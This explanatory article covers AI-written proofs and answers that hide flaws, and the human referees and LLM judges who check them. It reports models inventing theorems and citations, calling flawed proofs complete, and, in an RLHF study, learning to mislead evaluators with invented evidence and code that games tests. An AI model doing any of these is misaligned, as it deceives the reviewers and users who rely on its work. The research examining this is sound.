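The UCLA harness correctly showed where the voting inequality fails. For the rest, it relied on a lemma (an intermediate result) that compares unequal weights with equal ones. It presented the lemma as a consequence of published work, but the result doesn't seem to appear in the papers it cited. The referees also proved the lemma false with a counterexample.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used a similar lemma for the same problem, again with citations that didn't support it. The referees noticed that even a slightly weaker version of the lemma would imply a form of a known conjecture that is still open. If a model cites a "known" result that would settle an open problem, it has almost certainly made a mistake, but a reader will notice only if they know about the open problem.

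In the second failure, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem. The problem, contributed by Larry Guth of MIT, was about mapping one four-dimensional box onto another without enlarging any area. The model cited Proposition 9.1 of one of Guth's own papers for a theorem essentially equivalent to the statement it had to prove, but that paper contains no such theorem. Once the model had assumed it, the rest of the proof was trivial. All three referees caught this.

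The third was harder to see. The task was to prove or disprove that an equation for heat flow with random fluctuations has at most one long-run statistical equilibrium. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly answered that it does, and described its proof as complete. But the proof misquoted a published result. It used a property as if it held everywhere, when the result guarantees it only "almost everywhere", meaning that any exceptions have a total probability of zero.

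This difference invalidates the proof. Suppose the equation had two equilibria that occupied separate sets of states. Each set would have probability zero under the other equilibrium, so a statement that ignores sets of probability zero could not rule out the second equilibrium. The model's output labels this property the "key point" of the proof. Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

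This is a hidden flaw in the strict sense, and the solution's argument depends on the flawed step. The solution would still have passed a check against a key that recorded only "prove" or "disprove". The same happened on a tropical geometry problem about whether a certain symmetry exists. The referees faulted only Momus for defending the wrong answer. The other three systems argued for the right one, but none of their proofs passed.

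The referees often found that solutions worked out routine steps in great detail but omitted the hardest one. One solution explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. Another, in tropical geometry, was generally clear until the crucial claim, where it gave a vague paragraph about standard arguments and cited important books that weren't relevant. The amount of detail in a proof is therefore a poor guide to its soundness. A specialist can save time by finding the hardest step and reading it first.

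ProofCouncil solved the heat-flow problem by a different route from the human solution and proved a stronger intermediate result. In the same reports, all three referees rated its proof essentially flawless. The people who contributed the problem had needed four to five weeks to solve it, building on several years of earlier work.

### How far the referees agreed

Referees almost always agreed on whether a solution should pass. In Jiang and colleagues' list, they disagreed about this for only one of the 39 solutions, the badly written topology proof from the UCLA harness. On the four-way rating, they split on nine. But referees unanimously rejected 17 of the 39, many of them easy cases in which the system had admitted that its proof was incomplete or had tried to prove something false. The nine splits were 41% of the other 22.

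The referees agreed much less about errors. In eight of the nine passing solutions where a referee flagged a mathematical error or gap, at least one other referee found the mathematics correct. Annotators in the physics audit by Yeadon and colleagues also often disagreed about where the errors were.

Some of the referees who saw no error probably missed one. In other cases, the referee who raised an objection was mistaken or wanted more detail than a specialist needs. One referee of a geometry proof flagged an unclear step that, on further analysis, followed directly from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. The published decisions don't settle every disagreement, so we can't tell how many of the flagged errors were real.

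These agreement rates may also be higher than they would be for referees working alone. All the referees were in the same building and could ask each other mathematical questions, although they were told to make their own judgments.

Even after long discussion, a rating can depend on a guess about how hard a repair would be. ProofCouncil's proof in tropical geometry relied on a "fact" that isn't in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, but agreed that proving it would take substantial work. They agreed about what was wrong but disagreed about whether the proof could be saved, so two recommended major revisions and one recommended rejection.

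### The third batch

According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), roughly 30 referees worked double blind on the third batch, in October 2026. They scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, whereas the second batch had combined these in one rating. The problems had unpublished proofs of up to 12 pages.

Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a system that submitted nothing got 0. The negative scores were meant to discourage guessing. If a correct proof scored 1 and a wrong one −1, a system with probability q of being correct would have an expected score of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from submitting, so it would gain from submitting only if q were above 50%.

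Jiang and colleagues report that a score of 0.5 or more counted as correct, so a proof with some faults could still pass:

| System | Main model | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Used directly, without a harness | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege submitted proofs for only five of the problems, and three were correct. Its proofs were therefore correct nearly as often as those of GPT-6 Astra, which got seven out of ten. Humanize was the only system built on an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, and every proof it submitted had major errors. A harness doesn't always help. MerLean used the same model as the second system in the table but solved three fewer problems.

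The solutions were weaker in citation and exposition than in correctness. First Proof (2026) reports that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions got a negative average score for exposition. A referee can spend hours establishing that a badly written proof is correct. The cost of referees' time may soon matter more than the cost of producing a proof, since GPT-6 Astra attempted all ten problems for $36.

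### Reading the improvement

First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch. ProofCouncil's official score rose from six to nine, but technical errors prevented it from answering one problem in the second batch that it would plausibly have solved. Counting that problem would make its starting score seven and its gain two.

With ten problems, a gain of two could easily be luck. A system that solves half of all such problems has a 17% chance of solving seven or more out of ten, and one that solves 70% has a 15% chance of solving nine or more. The problems were also different, and may have been easier or harder. Models have clearly improved rapidly, given the many open problems they have solved since, but these scores can't show by how much.

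The problems aren't typical of mathematical research either. Each has a fairly short proof that a mathematician had already found, and the organizers chose them partly for balance across fields and levels of difficulty. For the second batch, they also wanted problems that a standard approach could not solve. That makes the test harder than a random sample of short research problems, but the limit on proof length makes it easier than research in general. *First Proof* also points out that proving a well-formed statement is only the last stage of research, after mathematicians have decided what to ask and developed the concepts needed to ask it. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on a random sample of conjectures from recent papers.

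Not all of the higher scores on First Proof problems come from expert referees. In September, Jiang and colleagues ran their own system on the second batch and recorded a pass on all ten problems, one of them for a partial result. A language model graded the proofs, and they caution that its assessments differ from expert validation. The best official score was six, but the two results come from different graders, so the rise can't be attributed to better proofs alone.

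### Review after publication

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 preprints on 372 open problems, far more than any panel of referees could check beforehand. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes the release. OpenAI presented 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The results include the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

Less than 24 hours after releasing the preprints, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 other proofs that had needed repairs, though they add that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics.

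If each correction concerns a different preprint, those 17 are 2.4% of the release. But this counts only errors found in four days, so the true error rate could be much higher. In the second batch of First Proof, thirty specialists took two days to referee 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each. At that rate, they would need about 37 days to referee 722 preprints if all were that short, but the quasi-Riemann paper has 199 pages.

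Formal proofs in Lean accompany 42% of the results. They greatly reduce the work of checking those arguments, but someone still has to confirm that each formal statement is the intended one. Readers have to follow the reasoning for the other results themselves.

An error in one preprint can also undermine another. OpenAI's 62-page solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem is meant to show that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results in the same release, and as of October 10 nobody had confirmed either of them. A referee could therefore find every step in the 62 pages valid and still not know whether the theorem has been proved.

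The 2.4% can't be compared with the failure rates in First Proof, because First Proof published every submission, including the failures. OpenAI released results for only 372 of the about 4,000 open problems its model attempted, or about 9%. The other attempts could include many convincing but wrong proofs or none at all, and outside experts can't tell from the release. Only ten of the published proofs come with the prompts OpenAI used and a summary of the model's attempts.

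Publishing first lets far more specialists take part than an organizer could invite, and each can start with the results they know best. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone will read a particular paper. In First Proof, by contrast, every solution had at least two readers who knew the field, even when it was painful to read. According to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), mathematicians' worries about AI include its effect on peer review.

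## Experiments on whether human reviewers notice the flaws

An audit can't measure how many errors its reviewers miss, because it relies on their labels to determine which solutions are flawed. To measure recall, the share of errors that reviewers catch, researchers have to give them answers with known errors and count how many they find.

Most of these experiments use answers with a wrong conclusion, such as a mistaken diagnosis. A reviewer can catch that kind of error by working out the answer independently and comparing the two. Flawed reasoning behind a correct conclusion would not show up in that comparison, so reviewers probably catch it less often than these experiments suggest.

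### Three minutes to judge an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on human ratings, makes wrong answers harder to catch. They trained small models on two tasks and compared how people judged answers from before and after the training.

In the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, saw two possible answers to a question about a long passage, along with a model's choice and an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

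The training barely changed how often the models were right, but it made their wrong answers more convincing. In the reading task, evaluators approved 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it. Their judgments after training were wrong 58.5% of the time overall, which is worse than chance. Training on a different set of human ratings produced a similar rise in approval of wrong answers, from 46.7% to 70.2%. In the programming task, approval of wrong answers rose by 18.3 percentage points.

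The trained models defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. The programming result is not very surprising, because training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious faults in the experiment. The software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model did not receive the passage. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

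When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the misleading behavior disappeared. They repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. They accept that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original experiment provides much evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect.

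Their criticism concerns how the models came to write misleading arguments. It doesn't change the finding that people shown those arguments approved about two thirds of the wrong answers. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which few people can read in three minutes. The result therefore applies to hurried readers who couldn't check the source, most of whom had no relevant expertise.

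### Physicians who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which the physicians had more time and better preparation. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half got the recommendations unchanged, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

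Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each response came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group that received errors scored 73.3% and the other group 84.9%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group that received errors and 90.5% in the other group.

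These averages understate the effect because only half the cases contained errors. If the first group did as well as the second on the three unaltered cases, it got about 62% of the altered ones right. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice, since about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping the second group rather than wrong advice harming the first. The problem persists with newer models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a similar trial with ChatGPT-5.1 and found that physicians scored 7.6 points higher when the advice came with warnings about its reliability.

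Physicians also miss errors when they edit a model's writing. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission.

Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that, for each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address it adequately. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, so others edited a draft but still left the error in. Three quarters of the participants considered the drafts safe.

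### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the system didn't suggest it. For example, a physician could commit the first kind by prescribing a recommended drug that the patient's chart rules out, and the second by not ordering a necessary test because the model didn't mention it. Errors of omission are harder to notice because there is no false sentence to object to.

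One explanation is that people have limited attention and focus it where they expect to find problems. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that explains over-reliance on automation this way. Suppose a thorough check takes ten minutes and always finds any error. If one answer in five is wrong, a reviewer finds an error every 50 minutes on average. If one in 50 is wrong, finding an error takes more than eight hours. As the model improves, a busy reviewer will be more tempted to stop checking properly.

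It is hard to know how the experiments relate to everyday work. In the Pakistani trial, half the cases in one group contained errors, so a physician who spotted one error had good reason to suspect the other cases. Physicians might be less alert with a system that is nearly always right.

Clear writing can also make readers less critical. People who explain something clearly usually understand it, so readers reasonably treat clarity as a sign of competence. But a model writes clearly whether or not its reasoning is sound. The explanation also changes the reader's task. A physician can end up checking whether each sentence seems reasonable instead of working out what is wrong with the patient, and many of the sentences can be reasonable even when the diagnosis is wrong.

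*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors. In another study it cites, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. However, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that directly tested whether fluent language makes automation bias more likely. Such a test would have to present the same errors in both polished and clumsy prose.

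### Experts, beginners and lay readers

Experience helps people resist wrong advice, but they still sometimes follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

When the AI's suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly and the most experienced 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. Experience mattered much more when the AI was wrong, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases where the AI was right would see little difference between the least and most experienced.

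The suggestions in that experiment were ratings without explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a comparison of physicians and lay people who read LLM explanations. Physicians tended to use an explanation to check their own thinking, while lay people were more likely to adopt it as their own. But both groups deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming a view, and physicians deferred especially strongly when an LLM explanation came first.

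Expertise in a neighboring subject may not be enough to notice flaws. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with incorrect AI output, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. Reviewers may therefore be especially likely to miss flaws in reasoning, since checking an argument usually takes longer than checking a conclusion.

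Even when a model developer and a domain expert notice the same error, the expert may see more of what is wrong. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, give an example from an answer about how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into use. The developer noted that the answer lacked detail and left out crucial information. The expert knew which test was missing, recognized that the sequence of tests was wrong, and explained that most of the lessons for improving the array had come from the tests the answer left out.

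These findings are consistent with the GPT-4V audit, in which physicians who answered more questions correctly tended to find more flaws. But none of them shows how often experts and lay readers catch the same hidden flaws.

### When a citation seems to support the answer

Citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive, even though they are meant to help readers check it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. For each of 16 questions, the physicians gave their own answer, then saw one from CORA, an LLM system that retrieves and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

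CORA helped overall. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The results depended heavily on whether a physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

| Starting point and desired outcome | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
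| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician didn't switch | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. When no citation did, they gave it up in only 2 of 25. The samples are small, and the researchers didn't choose at random which citations would seem supportive. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to see the sources as supporting the wrong one.

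Giving weight to the citations was still reasonable, because CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements in the first column of the table. A physician who switched to CORA's answer every time would have corrected far more errors than they introduced, but would also have accepted every well-cited error.

The counts also give an estimate of how well the physicians reviewed CORA's answers. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those, or 34%. A similar proportion of physicians caught each error in the draft messages, although the tasks were very different. CORA was right in the other 644 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored about five percentage points higher by copying all of its answers.

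*AI Consilium* summarizes three other trials in which physicians working with AI also did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, but AI did help in the two later ones. If a reviewer is less accurate than the model, some of the "errors" they correct will have been right. But these trials use written cases that contain all the relevant information. A physician in a clinic can examine the patient and notice something missing from the model's input.

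### A right diagnosis with a wrong explanation

One experiment did include hidden flaws. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, without the multiple-choice options. One group had no help, and the other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

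The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place and recorded how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model. When the model gave a list of diagnoses, they used the top one for this comparison.

| Format | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
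| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

When the explanation was given as step-by-step reasoning, radiologists agreed with a right diagnosis slightly more often if the explanation was wrong than if it was correct. With the other two explanation formats, they agreed less often if the explanation was wrong.

This is weaker evidence of inattention than it may seem, because the radiologists only had to give a diagnosis. Someone who spotted a false statement but still thought the diagnosis was right would count as agreeing. Agreeing was also the best outcome for the patient. The right and wrong explanations were for different cases, and with only 20 cases, the ones with wrong explanations may have been easier to diagnose. The experiment suggests hidden flaws did little harm to these diagnoses, but it can't show how many flaws the radiologists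 noticed.

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate overall, scoring 12.2 points higher than those without help and 7.2 points higher than those who saw little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to trust the model.

The table supports this only in part. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis much less often with step-by-step reasoning than with a list of five diagnoses, but about as often as with little or no explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it didn't (75%). The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference. It disappeared when they used only the cases where the model was equally accurate in every format, but this also excluded the cases where the format was most likely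 to matter. As in the dermatology study, the model alone did better than any group of physicians.

### How researchers check answers in their own work

In experiments with planted errors, researchers tell participants what to decide and usually give them time to do it, but people at work first have to decide whether to check at all. For *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use LLMs for half an hour on tasks they had already planned to do, such as finding literature or summarizing a paper. To avoid influencing them, the team told them beforehand that the study was about seeking information and explained only afterwards that it was about verification.

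The team identified seven factors that affected whether participants checked an answer, and found that the tools made checking difficult. Answers often didn't make clear which sources they drew on, or didn't accurately reflect the sources they cited. ChatGPT and Perplexity listed more sources than they referred to in the text, so a long list could make an answer look better supported than it was. None of the participants who used Gemini tried its feature for double-checking answers.

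Most of the participants were trained to evaluate evidence, but several had been working on their topic for less than a year. People often turn to a model because they don't know the subject well. For example, a lawyer who asks about an unfamiliar area of law is a legal expert but not an expert in the area they need to check.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues had scientists judge answers about the scientists' own papers, so lack of knowledge can't explain what the team observed. In the first phase, three scientists with 15 to 40 years of research experience helped analyze 68 questions and answers, and the team sorted the errors into 20 types. Ten more scientists then evaluated answers about their own papers, and the team showed them the list of error types.

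Without prompting, the scientists looked mainly for statements that were wrong or incomplete. The list appeared to help them find errors they had overlooked, particularly subtle fabrications and faulty citations. They had the knowledge to recognize these errors but hadn't been looking for them. However, the study had no comparison group, and rereading the answers might have helped too.

Tired or overloaded evaluators may judge answers by their appearance. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from several LLMs over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency and form, and accepted wrong answers that were well written. They also confused separate criteria, such as whether an answer was correct, relevant or supported. If reviewers do this, a high correctness score may partly reflect an answer's style.

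Oliveira and colleagues deliberately changed both the tasks and the scoring method between rounds, so it is impossible to say how much of the decline came from the heavier workload.

### Errors in expert-made answer keys

Automation bias can't be the only reason experts miss errors, because answer keys written by experts also contain many errors. The people who write benchmark questions usually work out the answers themselves, and colleagues often check their work before publication.

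Yeadon and colleagues found the 16 faulty reference answers among the 99 in the physics audit by reading the questions closely. They reported the errors to the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam. The error rate may differ in the rest of the benchmark, because the audit covered only certain kinds of question.

In mathematics, AI helped to find most of the known errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research group Epoch AI. At release, Epoch estimated that 7% of the problems had errors (Epoch AI, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). On May 11, 2026, it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarks in Leipzig*).

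A month later, Epoch released a new version that corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* shows that the errors were spread fairly evenly. Epoch corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in the main set and 19 of the 50 hardest. Some of the corrected errors may have been less serious than those counted in the original estimate, but the third of problems with fatal errors is almost five times that estimate.

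Stump and colleagues had a similar experience with their own benchmark of research-level questions, which 49 mathematicians wrote in the spring of 2026. Each contributor had to write out a full solution, which exposed mistakes in several answers. An LLM then reviewed the questions and flagged 16 possible problems. The mathematicians revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and removed three. As they tested more models, they corrected four more answers. Three of the new answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's, and the fourth differed from both the original key and the model's answer.

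A disagreement between models and an answer key is worth investigating, whichever is right. *From Small to Large* (2026) gave 3,076 medical questions to twelve models, and all twelve missed 107 of them. For 94 of those, at least eight models chose the same alternative answer. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the key to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. That is only a model's opinion, but it gives physicians a short list to check. The errors wouldn't affect every use of the benchmark, since the ranking of the models stayed the same when the researchers removed these questions and 60 others with doubtful keys.

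People have checked the disputed answers in another benchmark, MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a December study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 questions to twelve models and found 69 for which all twelve chose the same answer and it differed from the key.

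An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already found the answer key wrong on 34 of the 69 disputed questions. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, found 29 more errors and left six unresolved. So the key was wrong on all 63 questions that people could settle, and the models' shared answer was right on 61 of them. The disputed questions were only about 1% of those tested, so these figures don't mean that most of MMLU is wrong.

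Unanimous disagreement also misses many errors. MMLU-Redux had corrected the answer keys for 85 questions in the study, but all twelve models disagreed with the original key on only 34 of them. This signal alone would have missed the other 51 errors (60%), which expert readers found. The models also flagged 29 errors that the earlier expert review hadn't covered.

A wrong answer key can mislead a reviewer about the reasoning as well as the answer. One of the disputed MMLU questions asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. The answer marked correct was that both fall. But GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. If a household buys an imported system for $300, consumption and imports both rise by $300, so net exports fall and GDP stays the same. A model that answered correctly would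 be marked wrong. If a model instead subtracted the import but left out the household's spending, its answer would match the key, and a reviewer who trusted the key might not question the reasoning.

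## Automated judges compared with experts

Models have helped to find errors in expert-written answer keys, but usually after a disagreement about the answer indicated where to look. A hidden flaw causes no such disagreement, so an LLM judge can find it only by checking the reasoning.

### Eight judges read the physics solutions

Yeadon and colleagues labeled their 237 physics solutions mainly to test LLM judges. Eight models took part, from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5. Each judge decided whether a solution contained an error and named the first false step. The judges did this with different amounts of help:

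- **Blind:** the judge saw only the question and the solution.
- **Unverified answer:** the judge also saw the reference answer, with a warning that it might be wrong.
- **Certified answer:** the prompt described the reference answer as known to be correct. It added that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.
- **Revision:** the judge saw its own blind verdict, then the certified answer, and could change its mind.

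The team scored the judges by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity (the share of sound solutions that a judge passes). A judge that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing. DeepSeek V4 Flash came close to this. It flagged 94.5% of all solutions, which gave it the highest recall of the eight blind judges (97%) but a specificity of 8% and a balanced accuracy of 0.525. Fable 5 had the best blind score, 0.844, with a recall of 73% and a specificity of 96%.

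The average score rose from 0.637 for blind judges to 0.712 with the unverified answer and 0.796 with the certified one. This looks like a large improvement in checking physics, but the gain in recall came from solutions with wrong answers:

| Average of the eight judges | Blind | Certified answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on solutions with wrong answers | about 65% | about 95% |
| Recall on hidden flaws | 52% | 44% |
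| Sound solutions passed | 66% | 76% |

When the judges had the correct answer, their recall on solutions with wrong answers rose by 29.9 percentage points. Their recall on hidden flaws fell by 8.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −19.6 to +3.0. With only 24 hidden flaws, the fall could easily be chance, but there is no evidence of a gain. On solutions with correct answers, balanced accuracy went from 0.586 to 0.597, and the judges accepted more of these solutions whether or not the reasoning was sound.

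The revision condition shows the same pattern within individual solutions. After seeing the certified answer, judges flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed, but only 18.0% of the passed solutions with hidden flaws.

With the certified answer, judges also improved more at detecting that a solution was flawed than at locating the error. They named the exact first false step in 26% of the flawed solutions without the certified answer and 38% with it. The share of flawed solutions they missed fell from 38% to 17%, but the share in which they pointed to a step after the first error rose from 21% to 35%. Working backwards from a conclusion identified as wrong would produce this kind of mistake, though Yeadon and colleagues point out that the design can't confirm that the judges did this.

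### A program that reads no physics scores 0.888

A program that only compares final answers with the key would beat most of these results. It catches 83 of the 107 flawed solutions, but none of those with hidden flaws, and raises no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy is therefore (0.776 + 1)/2 = 0.888, which is higher than Fable 5's blind score and the average judge's score with the certified answer.

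The program does well because most of the flawed solutions have wrong answers. If a share s of the flawed solutions have wrong answers, and all the sound ones have right answers, the program scores (1 + s)/2. It would score 0.625 if s were a quarter and 0.5 if s were zero, though its ability to check reasoning would be the same. The overall score of a judge with access to the answer therefore depends heavily on the mix of solutions. Yeadon and colleagues recommend also testing judges blind and reporting recall on hidden flaws separately.

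### Certifying a wrong answer as correct

The team then gave seven of the judges 82 unchanged solutions with wrong answers and certified each wrong answer as correct. The share of solutions the judges flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they were blind.

In 177 cases, a judge working blind had identified the exact step containing the error. Judges went on to pass only two of these solutions when the true answer was certified, but 98 when the wrong answer was certified. A false assurance about the answer was enough to make judges approve many of the solutions whose errors they had been able to find.

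The judge also flagged sound solutions as flawed. For 50 of them, the team certified a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question, and flagging rose by 58.0 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge blamed a step in the middle of the solution, where the audit had found no error. To a reader, that verdict would look like a specific objection to the physics.

Stronger judges were no better at resisting false claims that an answer was correct. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions with wrong answers when judging blind and 19% when told the answers were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84% to 27%.

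A judge can reasonably give weight to an answer it has been told is correct, because a solution that matches a reliable reference answer is more likely to be sound. But 16 of the 99 reference answers in this audit were faulty, and a model that made the same mistake as the reference answer would benefit from the judge's misplaced trust in it. The experiment had no human comparison, so physicists might defer just as much to an answer they were told is correct.

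Fable 5's blind results are the best guide to what a strong judge can do alone. The published figures imply that it flagged between 7 and 12 of the 24 hidden flaws, so it missed at least half. Most of these flaws were harmless. The eight blind judges flagged the two solutions whose reasoning depended on errors 87.5% of the time, but two solutions are far too few to show that judges catch the flaws that matter, and some of these judges flag almost anything.

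### Mathematicians and judges grade the same proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with experts on full proofs. Five models attempted 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics. A team of 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs from 0 to 1, and seven LLM judges then graded the same proofs. A score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass.

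| Grader | Share of all proofs passed | Share passed of the proofs that experts failed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate is close to the experts' partly because its wrong passes and wrong failures offset each other. Out of 1,000 proofs, experts would pass 677 and fail 323. DeepSeek-V3 would pass about 128 of the proofs that experts fail and fail 83 of those they pass, so it would pass 722 in total. That is only 45 more than the experts would pass, but DeepSeek-V3 would disagree with them about 211 proofs.

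GPT-5.2 Pro was the strongest judge overall, but the experts had failed about one in six of the proofs it passed. Many of the models' nearly correct proofs contained a small but fatal gap, such as confusing two kinds of convergence. In one proof about arbitrary graphs, the model assumed that the graph was finite, which made the induction work but left the general statement unproved.

The judges' bias depended on the field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max scored proofs an average of 0.36 and 0.30 above the experts. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored them 0.14 and 0.15 below. Gonzalez and colleagues think the lower scores arose because the judges penalized proofs for not spelling out routine steps that specialists accept. Telling a judge to be stricter might therefore make its scores more accurate in combinatorics but less accurate in complex analysis.

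More detailed instructions had little effect on how closely GPT-5.2 Pro's grades matched the experts'. The team gave the model a second rubric that penalized proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation between the two sets of grades went from 0.69 to 0.67. A correlation wouldn't reveal a uniform drop in the model's grades, but the average difference from the experts' grades also barely changed, from 0.13 to 0.14.

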